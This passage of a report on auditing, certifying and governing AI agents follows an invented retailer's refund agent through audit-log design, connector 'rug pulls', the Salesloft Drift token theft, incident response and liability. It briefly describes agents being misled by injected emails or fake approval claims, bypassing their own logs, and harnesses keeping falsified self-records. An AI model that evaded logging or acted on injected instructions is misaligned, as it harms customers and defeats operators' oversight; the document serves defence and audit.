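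The record leaves out the model's explanation of its decision. An explanation can help the integrator find a fault, but an agent that acted on a false claim about a manager's approval would probably give that claim as its reason. A reference to the email that led to the refund is more useful because an investigator can read it.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose a minimum list of their own. They work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted their draft in September. The July version from the IETF (2026) requires seven items in each audit event:

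- the agent's verified identifier;
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one;
- the tool or resource;
- the requested action and the decision to allow or refuse it;
- the time and a linking identifier;
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision;
- any withdrawal of access, and its cause.

The last two items would help the retailer reconstruct a break-in, and the minimum record above lacks them. But the IETF list doesn't require a payment's amount, recipient or result. A log could satisfy the list by recording that the agent requested a refund and the system allowed it, without showing whether the refund was $9 or $900.

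### Six common claims and the evidence for them

Integrators and publishers often make broad claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every large refund". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The idea comes from accounting, where auditors must confirm that suitable criteria exist and that the evidence can be obtained before they check a statement.

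The retailer could rewrite the integrator's claim as "Every refund above $200 that the agent paid in March had an earlier approval for the same order, amount and card, as version 3 of the policy requires." The evidence would come from the agent's log, the approval system and the payment ledger.

Zhao applies this method to six claims that operators commonly make:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What stays unproven |
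|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one we documented | Records of each run identify the model, tools and controls, and these match the versions in force | That the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| Every external action is logged | The agent's log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every such action must reach | That no action bypassed every recorded path |
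| A person approves every external transmission | The server that issues permissions holds a user's approval covering each action and its details | What the approver understood; who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows a stated policy | The policy in force, applied to the records for the two claims above | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as a ban on identifying information |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, and a comparison with a record the agent doesn't write | That nobody could tamper with the log; events missing from both records |
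| Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions | The version tested, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeatable run | That the result holds in a new deployment |

Zhao illustrates the third claim with a document agent that emails files outside a firm. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment in advance, through the server that issues permissions. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded an employee's confirmation and the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the server's complete log held no approval, so that email alone contradicts the claim. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log for the relevant hour, and Zhao calls the case undecidable because an approval may have existed.

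The agent's own software wrote the confirmation, so an outsider can't tell a real click from a false entry. This may seem harsh on an employee who clicked "yes" in good faith, but the retailer could avoid the problem by having employees approve large refunds in a system that the agent can't write to.

A claim about every action is much easier to disprove than to support. One large refund with no recorded approval disproves the retailer's claim, provided the approval log is complete. To support the claim, the retailer needs evidence that it has found every large refund from March and that each one was approved.

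The sixth claim concerns test scores, which can mislead buyers even when they are accurate. Zhao reran a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations, some of which gave the agent more access than its task needed. A set of five rules for finding those configurations had an overall F1 score of 0.654, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both misses and false alarms lower the score. A trivial rule that flagged every configuration scored 0.601, so a publisher that advertised 0.654 alone would make its scanner look much better than it was.

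Zhao invented the email case as a teaching example and hasn't tested the method in a real audit, so we don't know how long such checks take or how often auditors would reach the wrong verdict. The retailer can already use the method in its contract, by requiring the integrator to state its claims in this form and say who writes each record.

### Three refunds missing from the log

In this invented example, the agent's log for a few days contains 1,000 refunds, while the payment ledger has 1,003 under the agent's account. The retailer matches the entries using the identifiers that link them and finds three payments missing from the agent's log.

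If three payments from a retailer's agent account are missing from the agent's log, there are several possible explanations. The agent may have bypassed the log by calling the payment service directly with a stored token, the logging software may have crashed and lost the entries, or an employee may have used the agent's account to help a customer during an outage. The retailer can rule out the employee if only the agent can use that account. It can then look for the payments in the records of the gateway that the agent's payments normally pass through. If they are there, the agent took the normal route and its log lost the entries. If they aren't, and the gateway's records are complete, the payments took another route.

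The retailer has to look for ledger payments without log entries and for log entries without payments, because comparing totals can miss both. If the agent left out one refund and logged another that it never paid, both records would show 1,000. The unpaid refund also matters, because the agent may have told a customer that her money was on its way. An ordinary program could run this check every night, so the retailer would learn of the three refunds the next morning instead of from a complaint in June.

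The ledger doesn't cover every refund either. If the agent can give store credit through the order system, those refunds never reach the payment service, so the retailer has to check them against the order system's records.

#### Why signatures don't reveal missing events

Publishers may offer a signed, hash-chained log as proof that their records are complete. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from some data, and it changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous one:

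hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone changes entry 500 from $800 to $80. Its hash no longer matches the hash included in entry 501, so a check of the log would reveal the change. The integrator could hide the change by recalculating every later hash and signing the log again, since it holds the signing key. If the retailer had saved the latest hash on its own system each night, the new chain wouldn't match the saved hash.

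A refund that the agent never logged doesn't break the log's hash chain. Entry 501 contains the hash of entry 500 whether or not the agent issued a refund between them.

Zhao proves that better analysis of the same log can't solve this. Suppose that in one version of events, the agent paid 1,000 refunds, all with approval. In another, it paid the same 1,000, then paid three more without approval and didn't log them. The log is identical in both versions, so any method that uses only the log must give both the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The only safe verdict is "undecidable" until the retailer adds a record that the agent doesn't write.

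Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who made 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. Signatures are still useful because they stop people from rewriting the evidence once a dispute begins.

### Microsoft's Agent 365

Microsoft released Agent 365, its control plane for agents, to all commercial customers in May 2026 for $15 per user per month, or as part of Microsoft 365 E7. Everyone who manages or sponsors an agent, or has one work on their behalf, needs a licence. With 12 customer-service employees using the refund agent and one administrator, the retailer would pay $195 a month. If the agent only ran overnight on its own, the retailer might need licences only for the agent's sponsor and administrator.

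*What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes a registry that records each agent's publisher, owner, platform, permissions, tools and certifications, and activity pages that show sessions, active users, running time and errors. Security teams can also search activity logs for risky configurations, such as a tool that runs with its creator's credentials no matter who is using it. That search feature was still in preview in May.

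The system covers agents built with Microsoft's own tools and those from partners such as Zendesk. At release it fully supported agents that act for a user and agents that work in the background with their own access, so it could cover the refund agent by day and by night. Support for agents that take part in a team's work was still in preview. Microsoft was also starting to detect agents that employees had installed on Windows computers without permission, beginning with OpenClaw. The registry has less detail on some agents because their platforms supply only a few of its fields.

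A retailer with a dozen agents from different integrators would benefit from a single list with a named owner for each. It would still need the payment ledger. The payment takes place in another company's system, so session counts can't confirm that $900 reached the right card.

Microsoft's marketplace policies require agents "extended for Agent 365" to be observable by the control plane and to be labeled as such. The label helps customers choose agents they can supervise. But the rule applies only to publishers that choose to extend their agents, and it doesn't list the events they must report. If the publisher's own code sends the activity data, Microsoft's copy would make entries harder to change later, but the publisher could still omit a refund. Microsoft could make the rule much more useful by requiring publishers to report each payment's amount, approval and reference number.

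### AWS, Google and export to other systems

A preview feature called registry sync also connects Agent 365 to AWS and Google Cloud. It finds a company's agents on those platforms and adds them to the registry, where administrators can delete some of them. Microsoft describes registry sync as a way to discover and manage agents, so the retailer shouldn't expect it to bring over a full history of what each agent did.

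The retailer would have to get that history from the platform where the agent runs. On AWS, the gateway is a better source than CloudTrail for payments through an outside service, because it has to read the amount to enforce the refund limit. On Google Cloud, Agent Gateway is the natural place for the same record. To find out what either platform actually keeps, the retailer can make one test refund, export the logs and try to fill in the eight fields of the minimum record.

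The export format matters if the retailer changes provider or uses agents on several platforms. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring data, gives different systems a common way to describe a chain of events. It normally links those events through Trace Context, a web standard that passes an identifier from one service to the next. Kuehlewind and Birkholz think Trace Context could serve as a basis for agent audits, but it would need extensions to cover identity, delegation and the state of an agent's permissions. So two platforms could both export logs in OpenTelemetry's format and still put the approver's name in different fields, or leave it out.

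### Legal duties and draft standards

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires that these systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes, and help the companies that make and use the system monitor it. The Act specifies minimum log fields only for certain biometric systems.

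These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants for a retailer is probably high-risk, but one that refunds parcels for the same retailer probably isn't.

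Once the rules apply, the system's provider must keep any logs under its control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes that the organisation using the system must also keep logs for six months. The Act defines a "provider" as the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A retailer that hired an integrator to build a recruitment agent and ran it under its own brand could therefore be the provider itself.

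Six months may be too short for some disputes. A log can also meet Article 12 without settling any of Zhao's six claims, because the article doesn't specify who must write the records.

American guidance is at an earlier stage. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can "log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to connect each action to a person's authorisation. They sought comments until April and set no requirements. Actions are easier to verify than intent, since a log can show an agent's stated purpose but not whether that purpose caused the action. A NIST draft from July covers how to document models and datasets but leaves whole systems for later. Zhao points out that it therefore has no defined field for an approval step. NIST is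 also planning sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents.

The IETF draft is stricter, requiring durable, tamper-evident audit logs from which an operator can reconstruct an agent's behaviour and authority. But it is still a work in progress, and compliance is voluntary. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's proposal is a separate individual draft, due to expire in November 2026 unless they renew it.

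### Privacy, storage and who can read the logs

Better records also expose more about customers and employees. Pozin and Baroudi describe how a company's legal team can search people's conversations with any of its agents and see which documents an agent opened. Other tools scan those conversations for inappropriate behaviour. These tools could help the retailer investigate a fraud, but they also let managers read what employees ask an assistant and put customers' complaints in another searchable store on Microsoft's systems.

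Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest keeping the text of a conversation separately and putting only its hash in the shared audit record. The retailer could then delete a customer's email when she asks and leave the rest of the record intact. If it kept the email, an auditor could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. But hashing doesn't hide short, predictable values. Anyone could quickly hash every amount from $0.01 to $1,000 and find the match, so the retailer should protect amounts by restricting who can read them.

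The linking identifier can leak information too. A payment service that receives the same identifier in several requests can work out that they belong to the same task and roughly how large that task was. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose using a different identifier for each outside service when the services don't need to compare records. The IETF draft advises against storing whole access tokens in logs, where a thief could find and use them, and recommends recording a token's identifier or hash instead.

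Storage is unlikely to cost much for an agent like this one. If each minimum record took 5 kilobytes, 400 refunds a day would add up to about 730 megabytes a year. Full transcripts of 200 kilobytes each would take about 29 gigabytes, still a small amount for a business. The larger expense is staff time to investigate mismatches and answer requests for data. The retailer could keep the minimum record for as long as a customer can dispute a refund, and delete the transcripts after a few weeks unless a case is still open.

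## Changes, incidents and responsibility after approval

An audit log should record the versions of the refund agent's model, instructions and tools because these can change after a marketplace approves the agent. Suppose Microsoft approved it in January. By June, the publisher has rewritten the prompt and switched to a new model. The courier has altered the connector the agent uses to look up deliveries, and a larger company has bought the publisher and moved the publisher's servers to another supplier. The retailer still sees the same name and badge in the marketplace, but the January review is now weak evidence about the agent it uses.

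### Which changes need a new check

How thoroughly a marketplace reviews a change should depend on what the change could let the agent do. If it fully reviewed every change, its reviewers would spend much of their time on spelling corrections, and publishers would put off useful fixes.

A new owner or supplier is easy to miss because the agent's package stays the same. Salesforce's *Security Policy Requirements* recommends that partners tell customers which suppliers receive their data. It also requires partners to keep their security contacts up to date, with a reminder every six months. The reminder might reveal that the head of security has left, but a fraudster who bought the publisher could enter new names.

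| Change | Suitable check | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| New icon or help page | None | Microsoft reviews every new version of a package |
| New prompt or model | Automated retest | Microsoft requires no submission if the package stays the same; AIUC-1 requires quarterly tests |
| New wording in a tool description | Automated retest | OpenAI keeps the approved wording if the new one fails; Anthropic lets connector publishers change it without resubmitting |
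| New tool or wider access | Full review | OpenAI withholds new tools until they pass; Microsoft leaves new permissions to the customer's administrator |
| New supplier that handles customer data | Full review of the supplier's role | Salesforce recommends disclosure to customers |
| New owner | Full review of the company | Salesforce has partners reconfirm their security contacts |

As an exception, the publisher should release urgent security fixes at once and the marketplace should test them afterwards, because waiting in a queue for testing would leave customers exposed to a known flaw.

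A marketplace could also approve some changes in advance. The EU AI Act has a similar rule. High-risk systems need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes that the system's provider planned and the first assessment covered don't count as one. For the refund agent, the marketplace could let the publisher switch models whenever the new one passes the same test with 300 injected emails. The publisher could then switch within hours instead of weeks.

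Sometimes the platform changes the agent. In August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that several standard agent actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password, would require a person's confirmation. Salesforce made the change to reduce the risk from prompt injection, and it protected customers even if their agents' publishers did nothing. But an agent that cancelled orders overnight might have stopped working until someone arrived in the morning. The change also didn't cover custom actions, so a publisher that had written its own refund action would have had to add the confirmation itself.

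### Connectors that change after users approve them

A publisher can win users' trust with a harmless tool and then make it malicious, which security researchers call a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial keywords and uploading the files it finds. The publisher leaves the version number at 1.0, so software that recognises an approved tool by its name and version would not ask the user to approve it again.

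*MCP-38* (2026), a threat list published in March, warns that the assistants and other programs that use MCP connectors don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. OpenAI's daily scan now partly addresses this problem for plugins in its own directory, but it doesn't help integrators who take connectors straight from the public MCP registry.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined that registry as it stood in August 2026. Of the 8,900 connectors with more than one published version, 51% had changed their description, software packages or web address, and 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan acknowledges that most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the customer's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

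The 51% figure leaves out connectors that have had only one version. If those count as unchanged, the share falls to about 21% of the registry. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed connectors for up to 89 days and found a similar pattern. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days and 19% within 89, although the 89-day figure is based on few independent observations.

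Neither study could track the tool descriptions that a model reads, which matter most, because the registry doesn't store them. The "description" in Bharti's data is a summary of at most 100 characters. Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 connectors and found no hidden instructions aimed at the model. The scanner could have missed disguised ones, but openly malicious descriptions seem to be rare in this registry. Connectors that had changed silently had about three times the odds of some other serious weakness, such as a server that anyone could use without logging in. Careless maintenance might explain both the silent changes and the weaknesses.

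Bharti tested whether a marketplace could save work by rechecking only the connectors that have changed most often, and found that this works poorly. A reviewer who could recheck 5% of the registry would catch only about 20% of the already known connectors whose descriptions changed in the next period, and roughly half of all changed descriptions belonged to new arrivals with no history. Bharti recommends saving a hash of each description, rechecking the description as soon as its hash changes, and scanning the whole registry from time to time. The registry had about 39 changed descriptions a day, which an automatic scanner could easily handle.

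The retailer can do the same at its gateway by saving a hash of each tool's name, description and input fields. If the hash changes, the gateway can block the tool until somebody has looked at the new version. The hash won't change if the publisher alters only the code behind the tool, so the retailer still needs payment limits and the nightly comparison with its ledger.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

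An approved product can also become dangerous without any change to its code or description. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales and marketing, published by Salesloft. Many companies had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, and it held an OAuth token for each one. In August 2025 an attacker stole those tokens and used them to copy the companies' data, without needing to deceive Drift's model.

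The break-in started months earlier. Martin's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* quotes Salesloft's summary of an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded material from several code repositories and added a guest user, then got into Drift's AWS environment, where the customers' tokens were.

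Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker first ran queries to count each company's customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then extracted the records, including up to 10,000 support cases in a single query.

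The attacker searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. People often paste such secrets into support cases, so a theft from a sales system could lead to break-ins elsewhere. The attacker deleted the query jobs, but this didn't affect the logs.

#### How many customers, and who cut the access

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) referred to a "small number" of customers. Salesforce has well over 100,000 customers, so both descriptions could be true, but "small number" gives little idea of the scale. CPO Magazine reported that the victims included security companies such as Cloudflare and Zscaler. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response*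 (2025) states that the data taken from the company was mostly business contacts, sales account information and basic support-case data.

| Date in 2025 | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its store | The stolen Salesforce tokens stopped working, and new customers couldn't install Drift |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disabled Drift's connection | Existing customers couldn't connect Drift again |
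| 28 August | Google announced that it had revoked the tokens for Drift's email integration and disabled the connection | Drift lost access to Google Workspace |
| 28 August, later that day | Salesforce disabled every Salesloft app | Customers lost apps that didn't involve Drift |
| 7 September | Salesforce restored the other Salesloft apps | Drift stayed disabled |

The stolen Salesforce tokens thus worked for at least 12 days after the first known theft. The email tokens remained a risk for longer. Salesloft first indicated that customers who didn't use Salesforce were safe. Google then confirmed that the attacker had read email in a very small number of Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

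Salesloft could replace the keys it managed centrally. Customers that managed their own connections with API keys had to revoke those keys by hand, CPO Magazine reported. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that attackers tried to access Okta's systems with stolen tokens and failed.

#### What approval could have prevented

Drift was in Salesforce's store, then called AppExchange, where products normally have to pass a security review. A reviewer could have limited the damage by asking why a sales chat agent needed permission to export thousands of support cases, and whether Drift's tokens should work from any computer. Narrower and shorter-lived tokens would have been much less useful to the thief.

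A review couldn't have predicted that somebody would get into Salesloft's GitHub account in March 2025. A well-timed audit of the company might have found weak controls on that account, but one that finished in February would have missed the attacker. Tests of the chat agent's answers would not have detected either problem.

### What Salesforce changed

From September 2025, Salesforce blocked most users from connecting apps that their company hadn't installed, as Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) explains. Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Hardens Connected Apps Security Amid Social Engineering Attacks* dates the announcement to 18 August, during a wave of attacks in which criminals tricked employees, so the change wasn't a response to Drift. It would hardly have stopped the Drift theft, because the victims had installed Drift deliberately. Salesforce's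 newer type of app connection, the external client app, is stricter. According to Salesforce, it can't connect to a company's account at all unless the company defines or installs it there.

Salesforce later set stricter rules for its partners' connections. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* required four controls by 11 May 2026. Three of them concern refresh tokens, the longer-lasting credentials that an app uses to get new access tokens:

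- Proof Key for Code Exchange protects the step in which an app first obtains its tokens. The Drift thief took tokens that already existed, so this control wouldn't have helped.
- Refresh token rotation replaces the refresh token each time the app uses it. A stolen copy stops working once the real app renews its access. If the thief renews first, the real app's next attempt fails, which may reveal the theft.
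- An idle timeout cancels refresh tokens that nobody has used for 30 days. It protects customers who stopped using an app months ago and forgot to disconnect it.
- An allowlist accepts refresh tokens only from the partner's own internet addresses, up to 256 in total.

The allowlist addresses the Drift attack most directly. Google traced malicious activity to servers at hosting companies and to the anonymising network Tor, and Salesforce would now reject attempts to renew tokens from such addresses. But the allowlist doesn't cover access tokens the app has already obtained, which work until they expire. An attacker inside the publisher's cloud environment, as the Drift attacker was, might also send requests from an approved address.

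A stronger option ties each access token to a secret key, so that a thief needs both. Salesforce supports this method, called DPoP, but its *Authorization Through External Client Apps or Connected Apps and OAuth 2.0* describes it as optional. Salesforce could require it for agents that can pay out money. Publishers would have to store the key separately from the tokens, or one break-in could expose both.

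Once a partner confirms that it has set up the four controls, Salesforce locks them so the partner can't turn them off. Salesforce may remove partners that don't comply from the store or suspend their connection. Docusign (2026), a large partner that provides electronic signatures, was still rolling out the controls in early August, about three months after the deadline. The rules apply only to apps that more than two customers use in production, so if an integrator built the refund agent for one retailer, the agent would be exempt even though its token could do just as much damage there.

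Similar attacks continued. TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025) reports that Salesforce revoked the tokens of apps from Gainsight, a customer-management company, in November 2025 after unusual activity. In June 2026 an attacker stole customer tokens for Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services from Klue, which sells information about competitors, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator. Datadog Security Labs explains that the attacker got in with a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never switched off.

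Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisory* (2026) on 17 June that it had disabled Klue's connection, about five weeks after the four controls were due. It isn't clear whether Klue had adopted them, so the case isn't evidence that they failed, but it shows why a platform still needs a way to cut off an approved app quickly. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes a year of campaigns that exploited trusted app connections like Klue's.

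### An incident procedure for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer's nightly comparison finds 30 refunds to cards that don't match the orders. The refund agent's publisher has 200 customers and keeps all their payment tokens on one server. The retailer, the publisher and the platform could respond as follows:

1. **Detect.** The retailer reports the payments to the publisher and the platform the same morning. Salesforce requires partners to report incidents to its security team immediately, and the platform should give customers an equally direct route, because they may notice the losses first.
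2. **Suspend.** The platform blocks the payment tool for all 200 retailers. The agent can still look up orders and draft replies unless there are signs that the attacker is using those functions too.
3. **Revoke credentials.** Each retailer cancels the agent's payment token at the payment service. Removing the agent from the store wouldn't do this. If the attacker has reached the publisher's server, the tokens for email and orders have to go as well.
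4. **Preserve logs.** The platform, the publisher and the retailer each copy their own records before anyone deletes or rebuilds a server. The publisher also keeps an image of the affected machine, because a clean reinstallation could destroy the evidence of how the attacker got in.
5. **Notify customers.** The publisher tells the other 199 retailers which tokens to revoke and what it doesn't yet know. If the attacker has read personal data covered by EU law, a retailer generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.
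6. **Reverse actions.** The payment service stops any refunds that are still pending and tries to recover the rest. The retailer also looks for honest customers whose refunds the attacker diverted. Nobody can undo a leak of customers' addresses.
7. **Decide on readmission.** The platform restores payments only after the publisher has explained the cause, fixed it and issued new tokens. A low payout limit for the first few weeks would contain the damage if the fix is incomplete.

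The publisher shouldn't be the only judge of its own repair. Salesforce restored Salesloft's other apps after Mandiant had validated Salesloft's repair work. Salesloft had hired Mandiant, but an outside investigator has a reputation to protect, so its findings are still better evidence than the publisher's word. The repair should also match the cause. In *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, Klue's chief executive, Smith, describes the company's recovery, including a new list of approved automated actions for its software pipelines. Since the attacker got in through a forgotten credential, a platform would also want proof that Klue had searched for others.

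### When a suspension is a mistake

Suspending an agent by mistake can do serious damage. The retailer handles 400 refunds a day. If a false alarm stopped the agent for three days and each refund took an employee five minutes, clearing the backlog would take 100 hours. The publisher would face complaints from all 200 retailers at once, and some of them would probably leave even after the platform admitted its error.

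Other software depends on these connections just as heavily. Revenue.io, which makes sales software, warned customers in *Migration to Salesforce External Client Apps* that they had to move to a new type of Salesforce connection by 12 February 2026. Customers that missed the date would be unable to use the product, and their Salesforce data would stop updating, until they migrated. An emergency suspension could have the same effect without warning.

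Salesforce's suspension of every Salesloft app lasted about ten days. Mandiant later found evidence of only "limited reconnaissance" in the environment of Salesloft's main application, so in hindsight many customers lost tools that the attacker had not used against them. But Salesforce couldn't have known this on 28 August, and waiting for certainty might have led to more theft. Even a reasonable suspension can do harm that turns out to be unnecessary, so the platform needs to revisit it quickly.

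During an active theft, the platform should suspend access first and explain within hours, because advance notice would give a dishonest publisher time to take more money. The explanation should identify the affected function, the evidence the platform can safely disclose and what the publisher must do to restore access. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear any appeal within a day or two. For lesser problems, such as an expired test account or a late security setting, the platform can give notice before it acts.

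EU law already gives publishers some protection. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must give reasons when they restrict what a user has published, and all but the smallest must handle complaints with human involvement. These rules probably cover delisting an agent. It is less clear that they cover revoking a token, which may hurt the publisher more.

### Who pays when an approved agent causes a loss

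Suppose the 30 false refunds cost the retailer $9,000. Under Salesforce's terms, the retailer could not expect the marketplace that approved the agent to pay any of this. Salesforce offers "no guarantees regarding the quality or security" of a partner's product, whether or not it has passed the review, and makes customers responsible for evaluating its quality, security and functions.

Anthropic's "Verified" label, the MCP registry and the payment-card council's directory of installers all carry similar warnings, which accurately state the limits of a check. But the terms leave evaluation to customers such as a mid-sized retailer, which relies on the marketplace because it can't test the publisher's server itself.

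The retailer can still claim against the publisher, but software contracts commonly cap damages at one year's fees. Under such a cap, a retailer paying $500 a month could recover at most $6,000 of its $9,000 loss. If all 200 retailers claimed that much, the publisher would owe $1.2 million, which a small company may not have. The retailer should therefore ask for a higher damages cap for wrongful payments and proof of insurance before it connects the payment service.

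#### Duties under EU law

The EU AI Act sets rules for AI systems before and during use, and its strictest duties cover only high-risk systems. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for defective products. It now expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

| Party | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Product Liability Directive |
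|---|---|---|
| **Publisher** | Assesses the system, monitors it, corrects faults and reports serious incidents | Liable for defects, including those its own updates cause |
| **Supplier of a model or component** | Agrees in writing to give the publisher the information and technical access it needs | Liable if its component makes the product defective |
| **Marketplace** | Checks the marking and documents if it counts as a distributor | Liable in narrow cases, mainly if consumers would think it supplied the product itself and it fails to identify a responsible company |
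| **Retailer** | Follows the instructions, supervises the system, and stops using it and alerts the publisher if it appears dangerous | Liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product and then supplies it to others |

Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, publishers of those systems will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, and less time after a death. That deadline suits investigations by regulators but would be far too long for revoking stolen tokens, so platforms need their own reporting rules.

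Neither law does much to help the retailer recover its $9,000. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, and the Directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for work. The retailer has to rely on its contracts and on national law. A customer whose address leaked may have to do the same, because the Directive doesn't cover a loss of privacy by itself.

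The Directive matters more for agents that can injure people or destroy their belongings, such as one that controls home heating. In those cases, a company can't use a disclaimer to exclude its liability to the injured person. A platform provider could also be liable as the supplier of a component if its model or runtime caused the defect, even if its marketplace only listed the agent.

#### Whether stricter certification increases the provider's own risk

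A provider's lawyers might advise against a stricter review, because more testing leads customers to rely more on the provider's approval and creates more records of flaws it knew about. This worry has some legal support. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a shopper who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval was on the shoes, even though the publisher had neither made nor sold them. The case concerned a physical injury, so a court might treat a company's financial losses differently.

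Better certification should also prevent some losses, but the provider's exposure can rise even when total harm falls. Suppose 2% of listed agents cause a serious loss each year and the provider has to pay in one case out of ten, or for 0.2% of agents. Now suppose a stricter review halves the loss rate to 1%, but customers rely on the review more, so the provider has to pay in three cases out of ten. It then pays for 0.3% of agents.

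A weak review doesn't remove the provider's risk, however. Customers can sue the provider over its own systems or its failure to act on a warning. TechNadu's *Salesloft Drift Breach Extends to Other Connected Systems, Salesforce Sued* mentions a class action over a separate breach in March 2025 that allegedly exposed the data of an insurance group's customers. Providers also lose business when customers stop trusting their stores.

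A provider can reduce the danger by stating exactly what it checked. It can defend a claim such as "We tested version 2.4 with 300 injected emails on 12 January, and it made no unauthorised payment", whereas customers who see a badge that reads "Safe" may rely on much more than the test covered. Lawmakers could help by protecting providers that carry out limited checks carefully and report them accurately, while keeping them liable if they approve an agent despite finding a serious flaw.

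## Whether certified products are safer

No published study appears to compare incident rates for certified and uncertified agents or integrators. AWS's figures on its certified partners cover only how fast those partners deliver. The best evidence comes from older certification schemes for websites, companies and browser extensions, which only partly resemble agent certification.

Incident counts don't show whether certified agents are safer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed agent failures and weaknesses from 2022 to 2026. It doesn't cover agents that ran without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. For 390 of the records, the sources give no information about whether a safeguard held. Insurers may eventually have better data, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for pricing agents'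 risks, expressly doesn't estimate real claim rates.

### Comparing marketplaces for agent extensions

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, come closest to a comparison. They scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. Skillsmp describes automated security scanning at installation, while the researchers found no documented mandatory review before publication at ClawHub. Yet 6.6% of the skillsmp listings had signs of malicious intent, compared with 3.6% on ClawHub.

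This doesn't mean that scanning makes a marketplace worse. The researchers sampled the two marketplaces differently, and ClawHub's rate was 6.3% before they added more of its listings. ClawHub also scans its skills, so neither marketplace shows what happens without checks. The order also reverses when Pandey and colleagues count skills whose access could do serious damage, whatever the publisher intended, with 65.6% on ClawHub and 39.0% on skillsmp. They decline to rank the marketplaces, which seems right.

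Other comparisons have similar problems. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that the share of vulnerable connectors ranges from 1.2% to 4.44% across four registries. It suggests that the registry with the lowest share vets connectors better, but doesn't test that explanation. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* found almost no critical problems on Skills.sh and rates of up to 10.9% on ClawHub, but it scanned only the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh and every skill on ClawHub.

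### TRUSTe's seal for websites

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million of the most visited websites to see whether those with trust seals, which sites display to reassure visitors, were safer than those without.

Edelman measured safety using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and checked for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

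| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
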